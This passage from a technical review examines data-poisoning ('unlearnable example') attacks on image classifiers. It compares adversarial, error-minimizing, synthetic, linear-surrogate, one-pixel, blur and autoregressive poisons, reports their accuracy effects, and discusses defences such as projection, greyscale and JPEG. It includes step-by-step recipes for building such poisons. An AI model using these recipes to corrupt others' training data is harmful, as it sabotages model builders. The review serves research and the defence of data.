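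The number of steps can't be the whole reason for the disagreement. Fowl and colleagues also tried an attack with a single large step, which left a ResNet-18 with 76.35% accuracy and a GoogLeNet with 47.50%. It would be strange if 20 steps did no damage when one step did this much. The untargeted attack, which both groups used, is also unstable. Fowl and colleagues report that some runs gave much weaker poisons, and that their published figures come from one of the better runs.

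Chen and colleagues improved the surrogate instead. They trained one ResNet-18 for 120 epochs and saved 30 copies of it during training. They pushed each image towards a wrong class using the sum of the gradients from all 30 copies, so that the noise had to work on the network at many stages of its training. This took 30 updates per image and about as much computation as 1,000 steps on a single finished network.

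With noise limited to 2/255, five victim models trained on the older method's poisons averaged 45.1% accuracy. The average fell to 21.3% with noise from the saved copies and to 19.9% with noise from 30 separately trained networks of five architectures. Two refinements to the single-network method lowered its figure to 17.5%. One pulled each image's internal features towards the average features of the target class. Since the size limit was the same throughout, the difference must come from the direction of the noise, and better knowledge of what networks learn improved that direction.

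In the same paper, Chen and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found them nearly perpendicular, both between architectures and between saved copies of the same network. This seems to contradict the idea of shared gradients. If the gradients had nothing in common, noise from one network should hardly affect another.

A small shared part would be enough to reconcile the two results. Write each network's gradient as $g_k=s+u_k$, where $s$ is common to all of them and the $u_k$ are at right angles to $s$ and to each other, with equal length $\|u\|$. The average of $n$ gradients is then

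$$\bar g = s+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}u_k,\qquad \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}u_k\right\|=\frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging gradients from several networks keeps the part they share and shrinks the rest. As an illustration, if any two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.05, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction, each gradient has a similarity of only 0.22 to the shared part, but the average of 30 has a similarity of 0.78. This would explain why ensembles help so much. It doesn't show what the shared part contains, and a supporter of the simple-pattern view could reply that whatever survives averaging over 30 networks is likely to be simple.

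### Error-minimizing noise is the hard case

This account works much less well for error-minimizing noise, which pushes images towards their correct class. If the noise carried real frog features, it would add them to photographs of frogs labelled "frog". The victim model would learn a correct association and should do well on clean frogs. But it does badly, so the features in the noise can't be the ones networks use to recognize real frogs.

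A likely reason is that the surrogate trains on images that already carry noise, so it can fit them while learning little about the features of clean photographs. The surrogate and the victim may still respond to the same noise because the same patterns are easy for both to learn, but that is the simple-pattern explanation.

Results with adversarially trained surrogates are also mixed. Fowl and colleagues made an adversarial poison with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and the victim models kept between 78% and 86% accuracy. They take this as support for their view, since such a surrogate relies on robust features. But it is also harder to attack within 8/255, so the noise may have been weaker. A variant of error-minimizing noise that uses an adversarially trained surrogate does work, and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.24% in tests by Liu and colleagues.

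### Predictions, and a compromise

If transfer depends on shared features, it should weaken as the victim's architecture becomes less similar to the surrogate's. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) say in *DiffUE* that it does, because different architectures represent images differently. But their victim models were all convolutional and appear to have been adversarially trained, so this is weak evidence about ordinary transfer. Adversarial poisons on vision transformers are a better test, since transformers have less in common with a ResNet than other convolutional networks do.

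The shared-features explanation also predicts that a surrogate that has learned few useful features will produce a weak poison. An untrained network has learned none, and a linear model can use only the crudest ones. Yet Liu and colleagues' poison, made with a linear surrogate, harms deep networks of several architectures, which counts against the prediction.

The two explanations could also be compatible. Following a surrogate's gradients may be one of several ways to find a simple pattern to attach to each label. Yu and colleagues' finding that a linear model can classify most adversarial noise supports this view, although Zhu and colleagues' later measurements conflict with that finding. The advantage of the class-targeted attack, which gives all the noise within a class the same target, also supports it. On the full ImageNet dataset, a ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on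 clean data, 36.63% with the untargeted poison and only 1.45% with the class-targeted one. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack pushes many classes towards the same few targets. The added features are then poor predictors of the label, so the victim model learns to ignore them even if they are real features.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that victim models use more than the features of the target class. They left the first five CIFAR-10 classes clean and added features of those classes to images of the other five. If the victim had only learned to map those features to the wrong labels, it should have misclassified clean images of the first five classes as the other five. Instead, it classified them well and put clean images of the other five classes into the first five. It seems to have used the noise itself to recognize the poisoned classes.

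On the compromise view, simplicity determines whether the victim learns the noise, and the features in the noise determine which mistakes it makes. Patterns with no real features should then transfer just as well, but they shouldn't make the victim systematically misclassify frogs as cats. If shared features alone explain why poisons transfer, these patterns shouldn't transfer at all.

To distinguish the compromise from the pure simple-pattern view, researchers would need to compare two poisons that are equally large and equally easy for a linear model to classify, only one of which contains real features of other classes. If that one transferred better, the features would be helping it transfer. Moving one class's noise onto another class's images would also show whether a victim model's predictions match the class of the noise or the class of the object.

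## Do poisons made without a deep surrogate transfer as well?

If poisons transfer because the surrogate and the victim have learned the same features, a poison made without a trained deep network should fail on most victims. Since 2022, researchers have made such poisons from fixed recipes, linear models and networks with random weights. Most of these poisons transfer about as well as error-minimizing noise.

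### A poison made from a fixed recipe

The synthetic separable poison of Yu and colleagues involves no model at all. The recipe works as follows.

1. For each image of a class, draw a random point from a Gaussian distribution, with one coordinate for each patch of the future noise. Multiply the points by a random matrix, a new one for each class, so that every class forms a cloud of a different shape.
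2. Move the cloud to a corner of a hypercube that no other class occupies.
3. Enlarge each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, put the patches together and crop the result to the size of the image.
4. Scale the noise to a length of about 1.3 and add it to the image.

The recipe uses the labels but not the images. It takes under three seconds for CIFAR-10, while error-minimizing and adversarial noise each took Yu and colleagues about an hour on a GPU. Each image gets its own point from the cloud, so the noise is sample-wise.

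The table gives their 2022 results on CIFAR-10, next to the 2021 results of Huang and colleagues for sample-wise error-minimizing noise from a ResNet-18.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after synthetic noise | Above-chance accuracy removed, synthetic | Above-chance accuracy removed, error-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 13.5% | 96% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 14.9% | 94% | 89% |
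| DenseNet-121 | 95.0% | 10.6% | 99% | 88% |
| VGG-11 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 77% | 77% |

VGG-11 resists both poisons to the same degree. Its differences from the ResNet-18 surrogate can't explain its resistance to synthetic noise, which is made without a surrogate. On the house numbers of SVHN, VGG-11 also kept 18.1% accuracy under synthetic noise, while the other three victims fell below 10%. On 100 ImageNet classes, it did no better than the others. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern for error-minimizing noise. VGG-11 therefore seems harder to poison in general on small images.

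The recipe also works on faces. When Yu and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, the network recognized the 50 poisoned people 13.6% of the time, slightly less often than with error-minimizing noise.

### Separable noise can still fail

Yu and colleagues say linear separability is sufficient for a poison to work, but one of their experiments contradicts this. They skipped the third step and drew a separate value for every pixel. The noise was still linearly separable, but victim models trained with random crops and flips kept high accuracy on clean images from SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

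A short calculation shows how much the patches help. The usual crop for CIFAR-10 shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 81 equally likely positions. If every pixel has its own independent value, the shifted noise matches the original only when the shift is zero, or about 1% of the time. If the values come in 8-by-8 patches, a shift of $k$ pixels along one axis leaves a share $1-|k|/8$ of the pixels under their old value. The average overlap over both axes is

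$$\left[\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=-4}^{4}\left(1-\frac{|k|}{8}\right)\right]^2\approx 0.52$$

So about half of the pattern stays in place after an average crop.

Misalignment may not be the only reason for the failure, because the experiment also changed how much of their noise images of the same class share. With more coordinates, the random matrix in the first step adds more scatter to each one, while the corners of the hypercube stay where they are. Images of the same class then have less of their noise in common, and scaling to a fixed length shrinks the shared part further.

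Either way, the recipe relies on some knowledge about victim models. Yu and colleagues chose patches because neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other and the noise has to survive augmentation. A poisoner can get some of this knowledge from a surrogate's gradients.

### A linear model as the surrogate

Perturbation-induced linearization, a poison that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, uses only a linear surrogate. The model $f(x)=xw$ multiplies the pixels by a table of weights to get a score for each of the $k$ classes. It can't represent a shape or texture that moves around the image, and such a model reaches only about 40% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

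The poisoner first trains this model on the clean images for 30 iterations and freezes it. For each image, the poisoner then spends 30 steps adjusting a perturbation $\delta$ to lower the loss

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\left(f(\delta),y\right)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(x-\delta),\tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

and clips it to 8/255 after each step. The first term is small when the linear model can read the correct class from the perturbation alone. The second is small when the model cannot decide between the classes on the altered image. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which gives most of the weight to the first term.

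The poisoner releases $x-\delta$. Since the model has no constant term, $f(-\delta)=-f(\delta)$, so the added noise, $-\delta$, scores low for the image's own class. In this respect, it resembles an adversarial poison aimed at a linear model, and a victim has to learn to associate noise that lowers the model's "frog" score with the label "frog".

The gradient of the first term shows how little the photograph matters:

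$$\nabla_\delta L_{\mathrm{CE}}=\sum_{j}p_j\,w_j-w_y$$

Here $w_j$ holds the weights for class $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to class $j$ when its input is $\delta$ alone. This term does not contain the image $x$, so it pushes all the images of a class towards much the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues also tried each loss term alone. A ResNet-18 victim reached 13.12% accuracy with only the first term and 90.71% with only the second, so hiding the photograph's content has almost no effect on its own. The mixed loss gave 15.98% in the same test, but the paper reports 12.77% and 12.87% for the same setting elsewhere, so differences of about three points mean little. The mixed loss was also slightly steadier under other augmentations.

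The poison transferred to all five networks in the study, all of them convolutional. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 12.77% for a ResNet-18, 14.05% for a MobileNetV2, 15.22% for a VGG-19, 17.70% for a DenseNet-121 and 20.32% for a ResNet-50. The networks lost between 87% and 97% of their above-chance accuracy. On SVHN, they kept between 9% and 28%. On CIFAR-100 and 100 classes of ImageNet, where guessing gives 1% accuracy, none exceeded 3.14%. Liu and colleagues think the poison works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones, but that claim about the victim networks needs separate evidence.

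Training the linear surrogate made the poison stronger, but most of the damage did not depend on it. A linear model trained on photographs may learn some features that deep networks also use, such as the blue background of ships, so Liu and colleagues also made the poison with a linear model that had random weights. A victim trained on this poison with random rotations kept 27.99% accuracy, compared with 18.15% for noise from the trained model.

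This result also makes the role of patches less clear. In a model with random weights, neighbouring pixels normally have unrelated weights, so the model's noise should be about as ragged as the synthetic noise without patches. Yet it seriously harmed a victim trained with crops, flips and rotations. Patches may matter less when nearly all of the noise is shared across the class and uses the full 8/255 budget.

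### Strength in a common test

Liu and colleagues also compared their poison with earlier ones on a ResNet-18 victim for CIFAR-10. The table's first accuracy column is for ordinary training with crops and flips. The second adds greyscale conversion, and the third instead adds JPEG compression at quality 50. The self-ensemble poison is the adversarial noise that Chen and colleagues computed from many saved copies of one network.

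| Poison | Source of the noise | Crops and flips | Greyscale | JPEG | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.45% | 88.84% | 87.87% | – |
| Error-minimizing | deep surrogate | 24.82% | 89.15% | 55.12% | 28 minutes |
| Adversarial, targeted | deep surrogate | 19.11% | 19.38% | 78.69% | 11.2 hours |
| Self-ensemble | deep surrogate, many copies | 8.94% | 9.61% | 83.08% | 7.4 hours |
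| Synthetic separable | fixed recipe | 23.92% | 82.79% | 34.72% | 2.5 seconds |
| Autoregressive | fixed recipe | 17.57% | 38.38% | 86.53% | 4.2 hours |
| Linear surrogate | linear model | 12.87% | 17.01% | 50.87% | 41 seconds |

In ordinary training, the self-ensemble poison lowers accuracy most and the linear-surrogate poison comes second. Liu and colleagues treat chance accuracy as the ideal, and by that standard the two are about equally good.

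The method behind the synthetic poison can do better than 23.92%. Liu and colleagues limited the poison's length to 1, while Yu and colleagues had allowed 1.3 and got 13.54% on the same architecture. The linear surrogate's limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a larger perturbation than either, so much of the gap between the two poisons could come from the different limits.

No single ranking of the poisons holds across the last two accuracy columns. Greyscale conversion removes most of the effect of both the synthetic poison and error-minimizing noise, because both depend heavily on colour. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, weakens the two adversarial poisons much more than the coarse synthetic patches.

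Liu and colleagues tested their own poison on five networks but the others only on the ResNet-18, so all these comparisons use that one victim. Their results show that noise from a linear model transfers, but not whether it transfers better or worse than noise from a deep surrogate. To find that out, somebody would have to test both kinds of poison on the same set of victims.

### One pixel, on the same victims as error-minimizing noise

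Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, made a similar comparison with a much cruder poison, which changes one pixel in each image, at the same position and to the same colour for every image of a class. To choose the position and colour, they tried all 1,024 positions with each of the eight colours whose channels are either zero or at their maximum. They scored each of these 8,192 options by how much it would change the images of the class, divided by how much that change varied from image to image. The search used no model and took about 30 seconds.

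The altered pixel far exceeds the 8/255 limit, but the poison's L2 norm is no larger than that of the others. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a norm of $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$, almost exactly the norm of noise that changes every value by 8/255.

Wu and colleagues trained six networks on this poison and on error-minimizing noise made with a ResNet-18. CVT and CCT are compact vision transformers.

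| Victim | Clean accuracy | After error-minimizing noise | After one-pixel poison | Above-chance accuracy removed, error-minimizing | Above-chance accuracy removed, one-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% | 89% | 93% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 23.96% | 12.76% | 84% | 97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 23.72% | 11.45% | 84% | 98% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98% | 27.06% | 17.95% | 78% | 90% |
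| CVT-7-4 | 87.46% | 27.60% | 18.21% | 77% | 89% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 26.98% | 22.19% | 72% | 80% |

Error-minimizing noise did the most damage to ResNet-18, the architecture that produced it. Wu and colleagues think the noise contains some features specific to the surrogate, which make it less effective on other models. The one-pixel poison uses no surrogate, so it serves as a control for how easy each victim is to poison. It removed about 5 points more above-chance accuracy than error-minimizing noise on ResNet-18, and 8 to 15 points more on the other five architectures. By this estimate, dependence on the surrogate reduces the damage from error-minimizing noise by 3 to 10 points when it transfers.

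That estimate depends heavily on one ResNet-18 result, which all five comparisons share. If that run came out a few points low, most of the effect would disappear. In the original 2021 tests, error-minimizing noise worked as well on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 as on a ResNet-18. It is safer to conclude that any advantage for the surrogate's own architecture is small.

The victim models in this test were trained with crops and flips, so the altered pixel moved around. A convolutional filter can detect a pixel of an extreme colour wherever it lands, which may be why a pattern much smaller than an 8-by-8 patch still worked. Although the one-pixel poison transfers well between architectures, it transfers badly between training routines. Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a random square of each training image, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to 61.68%, and RandAugment, which applies random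 distortions and colour changes, raised it to 71.18%. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy under the same augmentations was 25.83% and 51.66%.

### Deep surrogates that have learned nothing

Another way to test the shared-features view is to use a deep surrogate that hasn't been trained. van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) did this with error-minimizing noise in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*. They trained a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs noise within 8/255, to lower a frozen ResNet-18's loss on the correct label. The noise reduced a victim's accuracy by only 2% when the frozen network had been trained normally, but when the frozen network had random weights, a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy fell to 10.45%, averaged over five runs.

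The trained network probably failed because it added real features of each class to images with that label, which helps a victim model learn. A random network hasn't learned such features, so its gradients lead to arbitrary patterns that work only on the poisoned images.

van Vlijmen and colleagues got their best results by merging the noise of two generators, one of which had trained with augmented images. They tested the merged noise and a targeted adversarial poison from a trained ResNet-18 on four other convolutional victims. Accuracy at the end of training was lower for the noise from the random network every time:

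| Victim | Clean accuracy | Noise from a random ResNet-18 | Adversarial noise from a trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.42% | 9.91% | 21.93% |
| Small convolutional network | 67.56% | 13.58% | 28.28% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.37% | 10.95% | 14.54% |
| WideResNet | 95.64% | 5.87% | 8.78% |

This is stronger evidence than the one-pixel result, because both poisons stay within the same 8/255 limit and are tested on the same victim models. It contradicts the prediction that a surrogate without useful features must produce a weak poison.

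The experiment still uses deep networks, however. A ResNet with random weights still consists of convolutions, so its gradients favour patterns that convolutional filters respond to, and all four victims have such filters. The generator also learns from clean images and labels. It never receives the label of the image it is altering, so it has to identify the class from the photograph before it can add the right pattern. It failed almost completely on photographs from outside its training set. Training on altered ImageNet images lowered a victim's accuracy only from 89.60% to 85.40%. The result does show that the surrogate need not have learned the features that the victim uses.

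### Class-specific blurs

Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, also made a poison without a surrogate, by blurring images instead of adding noise. Each class gets its own small blur filter, in which one randomly chosen weight is 1 and the others are random numbers, between 0 and 0.3 for CIFAR-10. The poisoner blurs every image in the class with that filter and rescales the brightness. Poisoning CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.66% to 18.48%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 80.66% to 8.96%. Sadasivan and colleagues report that the poison works on seven architectures, including DeiT, a vision transformer.

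The blur succeeds partly because it changes the images so much, especially along edges. When Liu and colleagues clipped these changes to 8/255, the poison removed only about 5% of the victim's above-chance accuracy. Clipping cuts off the largest changes, which show most clearly which filter the poisoner used. When the victim trained without crops and flips, the clipped poison still reduced accuracy from 83.93% to 65.47%.

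Even full-strength class-specific blurs are easy to counter. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, sharpened the blurred images and filtered out some of their frequencies. Victim models trained on the result recovered more accuracy than they had with adversarial training. These blurs confirm that a poison can transfer without a surrogate, but they provide little evidence about transfer under the limits applied to other poisons.

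### Needed for transfer, or useful for strength

A trained deep surrogate is not necessary for transfer. The synthetic poison uses no surrogate, yet it worked at least as well as error-minimizing noise from a ResNet-18 on four victim models. A linear model with random weights has no learned features to share with a victim, but its noise still caused most of the damage. If transfer depended on features that the surrogate had learned, neither poison should have worked.

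These results don't establish why adversarial poisons transfer. A simple pattern is enough to make a poison transfer, but adversarial poisons could transfer for a different reason. The relabelling experiments of Fowl and colleagues show that the features in adversarial noise do carry over to other networks, whether or not the poisons depend on them to transfer.

A deep surrogate can hinder transfer. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a finding that one variant of error-minimizing noise, made with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, does not transfer to a DenseNet-121. This noise was fitted closely to one kind of surrogate so that it would remain effective under adversarial training.

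The evidence that surrogates add strength is better, but it is modest at the usual noise limit. The self-ensemble poison beat the linear surrogate by four points in ordinary training. But across the nine training routines Liu and colleagues tested, from no augmentation to mixing pairs of images, accuracy averaged 14.7% for the self-ensemble poison and 14.4% for the linear surrogate. The linear model needed 41 seconds, compared with more than seven hours for the ensemble.

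Deep surrogates may help more when the noise must be fainter. Chen and colleagues limited their noise to 2/255, where better surrogates cut the victims' average accuracy by more than half. Liu and colleagues tested the linear surrogate only at 8/255. At 2/255, a pattern is a quarter as strong relative to the photograph, so choosing the right direction for the noise should matter more. Testing both poisons at 2/255 on the same victims would show how much of the ensemble's advantage comes from information about what deep networks learn.

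## Does the added pattern have to be linearly separable?

A linear model can classify the noise of most poisons, including many that researchers computed with deep networks. Yu and colleagues proposed that this separability is why poisons work. The main exception is the autoregressive poison, which is generated by a fixed procedure. It spoils training in many convolutional networks, yet a linear model can hardly classify its noise.

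### How the autoregressive poison works

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, give each class a rule that computes every value of the noise from its neighbours. A smaller version of the recipe shows how this works. Suppose the rule for frogs is to take half the value diagonally above and to the left, add the value directly above, and subtract half the value to the left. The poisoner draws the first row and column at random, and the rule fills in the rest:

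$$\begin{bmatrix}4&2&-2\\-2&\mathbf{5}&\mathbf{-3.5}\\2&\mathbf{3}&\mathbf{-2.5}\end{bmatrix}$$

For example, the first computed value is $0.5\times4+2-0.5\times(-2)=5$. Different random starting values give a different grid, so every frog image gets its own noise.

One small convolutional filter can detect this noise. It holds the coefficients of the rule, with $-1$ in the last position:

$$f_{\text{frog}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&1\\-0.5&-1\end{bmatrix}\qquad f_{\text{truck}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.5\\0.5&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

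At each position, a filter subtracts the actual value from the value its rule predicts. The frog filter therefore gives zero at all four positions in the grid. The truck filter, which belongs to a different rule, gives $-3$, $9$, $-6.5$ and $10.75$.

The actual method uses windows of 3 by 3 pixels, so each value depends on eight neighbours, and each colour channel has its own rule. The poisoner crops away the random starting values and scales the noise to a length of 1. A random search finds the coefficients, rejecting rules whose values grow without limit and rules too similar to earlier ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same ten sets of rules for three datasets.

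They also built a network by hand to show that the noise is simple. For each class, it applies one filter, sets negative responses to zero, and subtracts the largest response in the image from 1. In the small example, "frog" would score $1-0=1$ and "truck" $1-10.75=-9.75$. With ten rules and 5,000 noise samples for each, this network classified every sample correctly without training.

The task is harder for a victim model because the noise is added to a photograph. The frog filter gives the same response to a poisoned frog photograph as to the clean one, because its response to the frog noise is zero. The coefficients of each rule sum to 1, so the filter also gives almost zero wherever the photograph is smooth. In a patch of plain background in a poisoned frog photograph, the frog filter therefore gives almost zero, while the filters of the other classes respond to the noise.

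In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, the poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.75%. Five other convolutional networks fell to between 9.24% and 15.17%, and a vision transformer fell to 19.66%. Cropping barely weakens the poison because the rule holds at any position in the image, and flipping an image only requires a mirrored filter. Fainter noise is still detectable because a filter that gives zero on the noise also gives zero when the noise is scaled down. At half the usual norm, the poison still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.28%, compared with 48.07% for error-minimizing noise.

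A later study conflicts with these results. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023), a DenseNet-121 trained on the autoregressive poison reached 82.51% accuracy, whereas the DenseNet in the 2022 tests reached only 14.90%. With a fixed random overlay for each class, accuracy was 80.63% in the later study and 9.96% in the earlier one. Coarser poisons did work on the later DenseNet. That version of the network may shrink images in its first layers, which would remove fine patterns and keep coarse ones, but this is a guess.

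### Why a linear model cannot read the noise

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' test with more poisons. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of the autoregressive noise to its labels, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images. It fitted nearly all of the noise from every other poison in the test, including targeted adversarial noise. Yet the autoregressive poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%, removing 96% of its above-chance accuracy. The noise therefore does not have to be linearly separable for a poison to be strong.

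The recipe itself explains why a linear model does so badly. The random starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing all their signs reverses the whole grid. So if $\delta$ is possible noise for a frog, $-\delta$ is equally likely. A linear model gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot\delta+b_k$. To classify both versions as frogs, it would need

$$w_{\text{frog}}\cdot\delta+b_{\text{frog}}>w_j\cdot\delta+b_j\quad\text{and}\quad -w_{\text{frog}}\cdot\delta+b_{\text{frog}}>-w_j\cdot\delta+b_j$$

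for every other class $j$. Adding the two inequalities gives $b_{\text{frog}}>b_j$. Only one class can have the largest constant, so for each of the other nine the model gets at most one of every pair right. With ten equally common classes, its expected accuracy on fresh noise can't exceed $(1+9\times0.5)/10=55\%$, however well it is designed.

The hand-built network avoids this limit because it checks whether a filter's response is zero everywhere. Reversing the sign of the noise does not change the result, but no linear score can compute this check. Detecting the noise requires only one nonlinear step immediately after a linear filter, and a convolutional network applies both in its first layer.

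### Separable noise, separable images

A linear model that can classify the noise alone may not be able to classify the perturbed images, and victims train only on the images. The table gives training accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both the noise and the perturbed images. The first two columns of figures come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and the last two from Zhu, Yu and Gao, who also tried a network with one hidden layer.

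| Poison | Linear model, noise only | Linear model, images (first study) | Linear model, images (second study) | Two-layer network, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.9% | 46.5% | 57.3% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 100% | 77.2% | 78.5% | 99.4% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 62.4% | 80.5% | 98.5% |
| Autoregressive | 39.6% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 96.8% |
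| NTGA | 100% | 31.5% | 97.4% | 99.1% |

Robust error-minimizing noise is the variant computed with an adversarially trained surrogate.

In both studies, a linear model did no better on autoregressive images than on clean ones. Adversarial noise is perfectly separable by itself, but a linear model fails to detect much of it once it is added to photographs. The two studies may have used different versions of the adversarial poison, which could explain the gap between 62.4% and 80.5%.

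A linear model can reliably find noise in a photograph only if images of the same class share enough of it. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured the average cosine similarity between the noise of two images, both within a class and across classes. The difference between these averages is roughly the fraction of the noise's squared length that belongs to a class-specific pattern. It is 0.54 for NTGA, 0.12 for error-minimizing noise, 0.02 for adversarial noise and 0.001 for the autoregressive poison. Taking square roots, we find that the class pattern is about 74%, 35%, 15% and 4% as long as the whole noise, respectively.

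These figures help resolve the contradiction over NTGA, which neither paper explains. A linear model should easily find such a large class pattern, so 97.4% is more believable than 31.5%. Removing linear patterns also restores most of a victim's accuracy on NTGA, as described below, which would be hard to explain if a linear model could not find them.

### What the theorems prove

Zhu, Yu and Gao prove that some poisoned datasets are linearly separable as whole images. Their first theorem covers class-wise noise in which every value is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability. For $N$ images, $C$ classes and $d$ values per image, the perturbed dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

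$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The proof uses the same idea as the earlier calculation for random patterns. It takes the noise patterns as the weights of a linear classifier and bounds the chance that the photograph or another class's pattern outweighs the image's own pattern.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $d\epsilon^2$ is about 3, and the formula's lower bound on the probability is about −845,000, so it guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the bound would become positive only at about 253,000 values per image, or a colour picture roughly 290 pixels on a side. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for any photographs. In practice, the same linear classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 training images right.

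A second theorem covers class-wise noise drawn in $k$ uniform regions and replaces $d$ with $k$ in the formula. For the usual 16 regions, the guarantee is even less informative, although a trained linear model fitted 99.87% of those images. Neither theorem applies to noise that a surrogate produced or that differs from image to image.

Zhu, Yu and Gao also measured how separability grows with the noise limit. A linear model fitted 76.6% of images with error-minimizing noise at 1/255, 93.2% at 2/255 and 99.9% at 4/255. With the robust variant, it fitted at most 78.5%, even at 8/255. That variant still limited a ResNet-18 to 25.30% accuracy, so they call linear separability "sufficient but not necessary".

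Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise without patches was already evidence that linear separability is not sufficient for a poison to work. The fixed random overlay is also perfectly separable, and its effect depends on the victim's architecture. In the 2022 tests, it cut accuracy to 18.45% on a ResNet-18 and 12.53% on a GoogLeNet, but a VGG-19 kept 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%.

### Removing the linear pattern

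Removing the linear pattern and retraining the victim model is a better test of what causes the damage. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do this with orthogonal projection, which needs only the perturbed images.

1. Fit a linear model to the images for 20 epochs. Its weights form a table $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one per class.
2. Split the table as $W=QR$, a QR decomposition. The columns of $Q$ span the same directions as those of $W$, but they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
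3. Subtract from each image $x$ everything that lies along those ten directions.

The cleaned image is

$$x_r=x-QQ^{\top}x$$

Since $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix, the linear model's weights now give

$$W^{\top}x_r=R^{\top}Q^{\top}x-R^{\top}Q^{\top}QQ^{\top}x=0$$

That model therefore gives every image the same scores and can no longer distinguish the classes. The images keep the other 3,062 dimensions. The drop in accuracy on clean data is fairly small, from 94.37% to 90.16% for a ResNet-18 trained on projected images.

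The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the poisoned accuracy and 90.16% the projection closed.

| Poison | ResNet-18, poisoned | After projection | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 89.98% | 100% |
| Synthetic separable | 25.75% | 87.99% | 97% |
| One-pixel | 15.35% | 87.94% | 97% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 82.21% | 84% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 65.17% | 62% |
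| Adversarial | 7.96% | 14.74% | 8% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 13.03% | −1% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 26.86% | 25.83% | −2% |

The success on sample-wise error-minimizing noise is more informative than the success on class-wise noise. Ten directions can contain all of the class-wise noise, so removing them would restore accuracy whatever made the poison work. In the sample-wise noise, the class pattern has only about a third of the length of the whole noise, so the projection probably left most of the noise in place. The victim still recovered 62% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the linear part caused much of the damage.

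The failures are much weaker evidence about whether the added pattern is linearly separable, because the projection removes whatever the linear model relied on, which need not be the noise. For the last three poisons in the table, the learned weights looked like those of a model trained on clean photographs. The method had found and removed ordinary image content, such as the typical colours of a class, instead of the noise. Adversarial noise is the clearest example, because it is perfectly separable without the photographs.

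Whether the projection fails also depends on the victim model. With the autoregressive poison, the same projection did not improve a ResNet-18's accuracy but raised a vision transformer's from 17.13% to 35.11%.

A researcher who has the clean images could run a stronger test by fitting the linear model to the adversarial noise alone and removing the directions it uses from the perturbed images. Noise that varies within a class might still separate the classes along other directions, so the researcher would have to repeat this until a linear model could no longer classify the remaining noise. If the poison still worked after that, it would not depend on a linear pattern.

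### Greyscale and JPEG

Greyscale conversion and JPEG compression can remove the pattern without first identifying it. Tests by Liu and colleagues in 2026 show that both can work where projection fails.

Robust error-minimizing noise is the clearest case. Projection did not help against it, but greyscale conversion raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.24% to 69.35%, compared with 88.84% for clean greyscale images. So the noise contained a harmful colour pattern that the projection had missed. Shuffling the colour channels also weakened ordinary error-minimizing noise, raising accuracy from 24.82% to 57.64%.

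The autoregressive poison, by contrast, loses almost all its effect under JPEG but keeps much of it in greyscale. The noise depends on exact relations between neighbouring pixels, which JPEG destroys when it rounds away fine detail. Greyscale conversion mixes three channels that follow different rules, but applying the three matching filters one after another to the mixed noise would still give zero. The pattern therefore survives, but it is harder to detect because the three filters combine into one of 7 by 7 pixels.

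Neither treatment can show why adversarial noise works. JPEG compression weakens the noise, but it would do so whether the victim model had learned a simple pattern or fragile features of other classes, because both can consist of fine detail.

### Raising separability on purpose, or doing without it

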